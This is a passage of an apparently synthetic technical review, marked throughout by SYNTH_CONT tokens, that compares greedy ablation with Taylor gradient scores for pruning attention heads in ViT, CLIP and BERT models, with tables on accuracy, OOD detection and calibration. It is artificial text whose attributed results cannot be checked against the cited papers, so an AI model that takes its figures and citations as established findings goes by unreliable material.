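The size of the budget doesn't seem to explain the result. On ImageNet, Gabetni and colleagues also removed an average of 2, 4, 6 or 8 heads per layer. Both methods did worse as they removed more heads, but accuracy and AUROC fell more slowly with greedy ablation.

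The evidence on calibration is less consistent. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was about one percentage point on ImageNet for the intact model and both pruned ones. On SST-2 it was 5 points for the intact model, 6 after Taylor pruning and 2 after greedy ablation. The ImageNet experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that ordinary pruning damages calibration, even though Taylor pruning lowered accuracy the most there.

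### After fine-tuning

Gabetni and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models, using the same recipe for both methods. AUROC in this table is averaged over all the OOD test sets.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intact | 80.67% | 84.40% |
| | Taylor | 80.68% | 84.38% |
| | Greedy | 80.22% | 85.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intact | 92.15% | 85.46% |
| | Taylor | 91.59% | 88.79% |
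| | Greedy | 91.67% | 89.77% |
| SST-2 | Intact | 92.55% | 70.16% |
| | Taylor | 92.43% | 70.95% |
| | Greedy | 92.78% | 75.04% |

Greedy ablation's accuracy advantage disappeared after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 14.2 points to the Taylor model's accuracy and 6.6 to the greedy model's, which left the Taylor model ahead by 0.46 points. The greedy model's lead on the other two datasets was only eight images and three sentences, respectively. Fine-tuning updated the MLPs as well as the remaining heads, so the network could probably relearn most of what the removed heads had done.

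The greedy model kept its advantage in OOD detection. With ImageNet, it had the higher AUROC on all four test sets, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and with SST-2 it led on all seven text sets. With CIFAR-100, it led only on handwritten digits (by 3.7 points) and house numbers (by 1.6). On the other three sets, the methods tied or Taylor was slightly ahead.

One fine-tuned model per method is weak evidence for a 1.3-point gap on ImageNet. However, the paper's experiments on ensemble diversity include another fine-tuned greedy model, and its accuracy of 80.11% and AUROC of 85.43% are close to the first one's. The ensembles show the same trade-off. Merging three Taylor-pruned models gave 81.20% accuracy and 85.36% AUROC, while merging three greedy circuits gave 80.88% and 86.29%.

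Comparisons with the intact model are less fair. The ImageNet recipe gave the pruned models 120,000 further training steps, with stronger image augmentation than the intact model had received. The extra training could be why the greedy model's AUROC is higher than the intact model's.

Taylor pruning did better on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures corrupted with noise, blur and simulated weather at five levels of severity. The fine-tuned Taylor model classified 55.00% of them correctly, compared with 53.59% for the greedy model and 53.47% for the intact one. Its lead over the greedy model grew from 0.6 points at the mildest level to 2.3 at the most severe, so its slightly better accuracy on clean images can't explain the whole lead.

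This result is in tension with the case for circuits made by Gabetni and colleagues, who argue that ordinary pruning is especially harmful on noisy data and that circuits stay stable under noise. But their proof concerns models that haven't been retrained, and they don't report accuracy on corrupted images before fine-tuning.

### What else differed between the methods

The experiment changed several things at once, so measuring each removal's effect instead of estimating it may not fully explain why the greedy circuits did better.

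The most obvious difference is that the combined score uses examples of unfamiliar (OOD) images and the Taylor score doesn't. The circuit selected for accuracy alone also used no OOD data, yet before retraining it still beat Taylor pruning on ImageNet, with 73.41% accuracy against 66.46% and an average AUROC of 80.80% against 77.05%. OOD data therefore can't explain the accuracy gap, and more than three-quarters of the AUROC gap remains without it.

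Using OOD data raised AUROC by about 1.1 points before fine-tuning, and the greedy model's remaining lead after fine-tuning was 1.3 points. Most of that lead could come from the data, but we can't check this because the paper doesn't report a fine-tuned accuracy circuit.

The two methods may also have used different amounts of ordinary data. Gabetni and colleagues describe the Taylor calibration set only as small and don't say how many images each greedy trial used.

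Another difference is that Taylor pruning removed four heads from every layer of ViT-B/16, while the greedy search could remove them from any layer. A per-layer quota does harm if the model needs every head in one layer and hardly any in another. Gabetni and colleagues computed a Taylor ranking across the whole model, but only to compare the heads it selected with those the greedy search selected. They don't report the model's accuracy after pruning by that ranking.

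Dropping the quota would not necessarily have helped. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) ranked heads across whole language models with a similar weight-times-gradient score, computed once from 32 text samples. They measured the effect of removing heads by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With half the heads removed, the gradient score gave the best perplexity of their methods on LLaMA-3-8B (47.9), but it gave 13,485 on RoBERTa-large, where a score based only on the size of the weights gave 45.8. On Mistral-7B, perplexity fell from 93.6 with an eighth of the heads removed to 13.3 with a quarter removed, which means the ranking misses how the heads interact. Dewage and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't test measured ablation, so their results show only that the strength of a gradient baseline varies a great deal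 between models.

The Taylor score doesn't estimate the effect of removing a head, so a score based on the slope of the head's gate would have been a more natural comparison. But even the gate-based score can fail where the loss is flat around the intact model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes this weakness of single-point gradients for connections between components. Gabetni and colleagues don't compare their Taylor scores with the measured effects of removing heads, so it isn't clear whether flatness caused the poor choices.

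### The CLIP comparison

The largest reported gap between greedy ablation and gradient scores is on OpenCLIP, which Gabetni and colleagues pruned without retraining. Averaged over nine datasets, accuracy was 73.65% for the intact model, 71.91% after greedy ablation and 60.75% after Taylor pruning. Calibration error fell from 8.7 to 4.0 points with greedy ablation and rose to 13.8 with Taylor pruning.

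Both methods removed 24 heads, but Taylor pruning took all of them from the image encoder. The greedy search could also remove heads from the text encoder, so it may have damaged the image encoder less.

The gap between the methods also varied widely across datasets. On CIFAR-100, Taylor pruning cut accuracy from 75.59% to 37.11%, while greedy ablation cut it only to 71.79%. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, the two pruned models were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy. Without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average gap shrinks from 11.2 points to 5.5.

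Another experiment partly removes the confound. Gabetni and colleagues also built an ensemble from greedy circuits that pruned only the image encoder, and it averaged 72.92% accuracy without retraining. They added CIFAR-100 to the search data for these circuits because performance suffered without it, which gives the ensemble an unfair advantage on the CIFAR datasets. On the other seven datasets, the ensemble averaged 69.6%, compared with 63.6% for the single Taylor-pruned model. When they pruned both encoders, merging three circuits added about two points of accuracy over one circuit. If merging added a similar amount here, a single greedy circuit with only the image encoder pruned would still be about four points ahead.

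### How far the selections agree

Gabetni and colleagues report that the greedy and Taylor selections for ViT-B/16 overlap by only 25%, or 29% when the Taylor ranking covers the whole model. They take this as a sign that the two methods produce very different networks. However, they don't define the overlap, name the dataset, or give the overlap expected by chance, without which the figures mean little.

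The overlap figures must refer to the heads that the methods removed, because they are too low for the heads kept. On ImageNet each method kept 96 of 144 heads, and any two sets of that size share at least 48, which is half of each set. On CIFAR-100 each method kept 120, so the minimum is higher.

Two random sets of 48 heads would share 16 on average, which is an overlap of 33% if overlap means the shared fraction of each set, or 20% if it means intersection over union (16 shared heads out of 80 distinct heads across both sets). The two methods therefore agree less than chance by the first definition and slightly more than chance by the second.

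The rounded figures of 25% and 29% fit the shared fraction better than intersection over union. With 48 removed heads, sharing 12 gives 25.0% and sharing 14 gives 29.2%. Intersection over union can't round to 29%, because 21 shared heads give 28.0% and 22 give 29.7%. If the figures are for CIFAR-100, where 24 heads are removed, the shared fraction still fits, with 6 and 7 shared heads. In that case, the overlap expected by chance is 4 heads, or 17%.

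The result is similar for both datasets. The number of heads shared by two random sets has a standard deviation of about 2.7 for sets of 48 and 1.7 for sets of 24, so all of these counts are within two standard deviations of the overlap expected if the two methods had chosen heads to remove independently.

Two sound methods can choose different heads if many heads are nearly interchangeable, so the difference doesn't make either selection random. The overlap between two greedy searches on different images would also be a useful baseline.

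### Why earlier results favoured gradients

Older experiments had the opposite result. In 2019, Michel and colleagues pruned heads from their translation model and BERT, once in the order given by gradient scores and once in the order given by a one-shot ablation ranking. The gradient order was faster to compute and kept performance higher.

The ablation order did worse than the gradient-based order even though Michel and colleagues measured the single removals on the same test data they used to evaluate the pruned models. This is why they call the ablation order an "oracle". The measured effect of each removal was exact for that data, so sampling error can't explain the result. The order failed because the effects of removing heads one at a time didn't predict the effect of removing many together.

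Hao and colleagues repeated this comparison in 2020 with BERT on four text-classification tasks, including SST-2. They ranked the heads once, using 200 examples, and again found that the change in accuracy was a weaker guide than gradient-based scores. With so few examples, many heads probably tied on accuracy, whereas a gradient score gives nearly every head a different value.

Neither result contradicts the 2025 one, because both papers tested one-shot rankings and never remeasured the remaining heads after a removal. However, the older results show that measuring real removals isn't enough by itself.

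### Averaging over many subsets

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, found another way to account for combinations. They measure a head's effect with many different sets of other heads switched off, and average the results. The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. If $R_\pi(h)$ is the set of heads that come before h in a random order of removal π, the head's value is

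$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[S\big(M_{\setminus R_\pi(h)}\big) - S\big(M_{\setminus (R_\pi(h) \cup \{h\})}\big)\Big]$$

A positive value means the head helps on average, and a negative value means it hurts. Like greedy ablation, the method uses accuracy directly and needs no gradients.

Suppose a model has two duplicate heads and a third, independent head. It loses 1 point if one duplicate is removed, 40 if both are, and another 10 whenever the third head is removed. Each duplicate's Shapley value is 20, the average of the 1 point lost when it is removed first and the 39 lost when it is removed second. When two heads must be removed, one-shot ablation removes both duplicates and loses 40 points. A Shapley ranking removes the third head and then one duplicate, losing 11 points. Greedy ablation also loses 11, but removes the duplicate first. When only one head must be removed, greedy ablation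 therefore loses 1 point and the Shapley ranking loses 10.

Shapley values can also identify a cancelling pair of heads, which greedy ablation misses. If removing either head alone lowers the score by 20 points and removing the other as well restores those points, each head's Shapley value is the average of 20 and −20, or zero, so both rank as dispensable.

The exact average covers too many subsets to compute, so Held and Yang sample random orders for turning heads off. They stop following each order once half the heads are off, and stop sampling a head once they are confident it does no harm. Even so, their method took about 100 times as much computation as a gradient ranking.

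They tested it on XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, after training it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 15 languages, they scored the heads on 512 examples and removed the four to nine heads with negative values. Average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.2% without any change to the weights. Removing the same number of heads by Michel and colleagues' gradient score gave 74.1%. One would expect this gap because the gradient score ignores sign.

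The contrast was sharper for labelling parts of speech in Chinese. Removing the 18 heads that the Shapley values marked as harmful raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 heads chosen by gradient score lowered it to 48.9%, while removing 18 chosen at random raised it to 55.3%.

Held and Yang also removed all the heads one by one in each order, again on the sentence-pair task. Averaged over all stages, the Shapley order was only 0.6 points more accurate than the gradient order. It led by 12.2 points with 44% of the model's capacity left, but the gradient order was better once more than 80% of the heads were gone. By then neither model did much better than chance. The Shapley method's shortcut may have contributed to its order doing worse at this stage, because it never measures heads once most of the others are off.

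These results support measuring the effect of removing heads over estimating it from gradients, when the measurements cover many combinations of heads. They don't show whether Shapley values are better or worse than greedy ablation, because Held and Yang didn't test greedy ablation.

### The missing comparison

The published experiments pair different kinds of ablation with different kinds of gradient ranking.

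| Study | Ablation | Gradients | Better without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Each head once | Computed once | Gradients |
| Hao and colleagues | Each head once | Computed once | Gradients |
| Held and Yang | Averaged over many subsets | Computed once | Ablation, on average |
| Gabetni and colleagues | Repeated after every removal | Recomputed after each layer | Ablation |
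| *Greedy-Gnorm* | Not tested | Recomputed after every removal | – |

None of these studies compares greedy ablation against gradient scores that are recomputed after every removal. Gabetni and colleagues come closest, but their Taylor method updates its gradients only 12 times for 48 removals, removing four heads from a layer between updates. *Greedy-Gnorm* recomputes gradients after every removal but compares its method only with attention entropy, random removal and reversed rankings. Parnami and colleagues compared their faster version of the greedy loop only with random removal.

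Parnami and colleagues, who measured the effect of removing heads, and Michel and colleagues, who ranked heads once by gradient score, both removed about 40% of BERT's heads with little or no loss in performance. But one team tested on classifying reviews and the other on judging pairs of sentences, so the results don't show which method would do better on the same task.

A fair test would apply both methods to the same trained model, with the same examples and the same number of heads to remove, and let each method remove heads from any layer. The gradient method would recompute its gate-based score after every removal. The greedy method would run twice, scoring removals by accuracy in one run and by the loss used to compute the gradients in the other. If only the accuracy version beat the gradient method, the benefit would come from the choice of score; if both versions did, it would come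 from measuring the effect of each removal instead of estimating it from gradients. Repeating the test on different samples of data, and also removing the same number of heads at random, would show whether the differences exceed the noise.

The test should also compare the methods using the same total amount of computation. For 48 removals from ViT-B/16, greedy ablation needs about 40 times as much computation per example as recomputing the gradients for each removal. The gradient method could therefore use about 40 times as many examples, which might make up for some of its errors.
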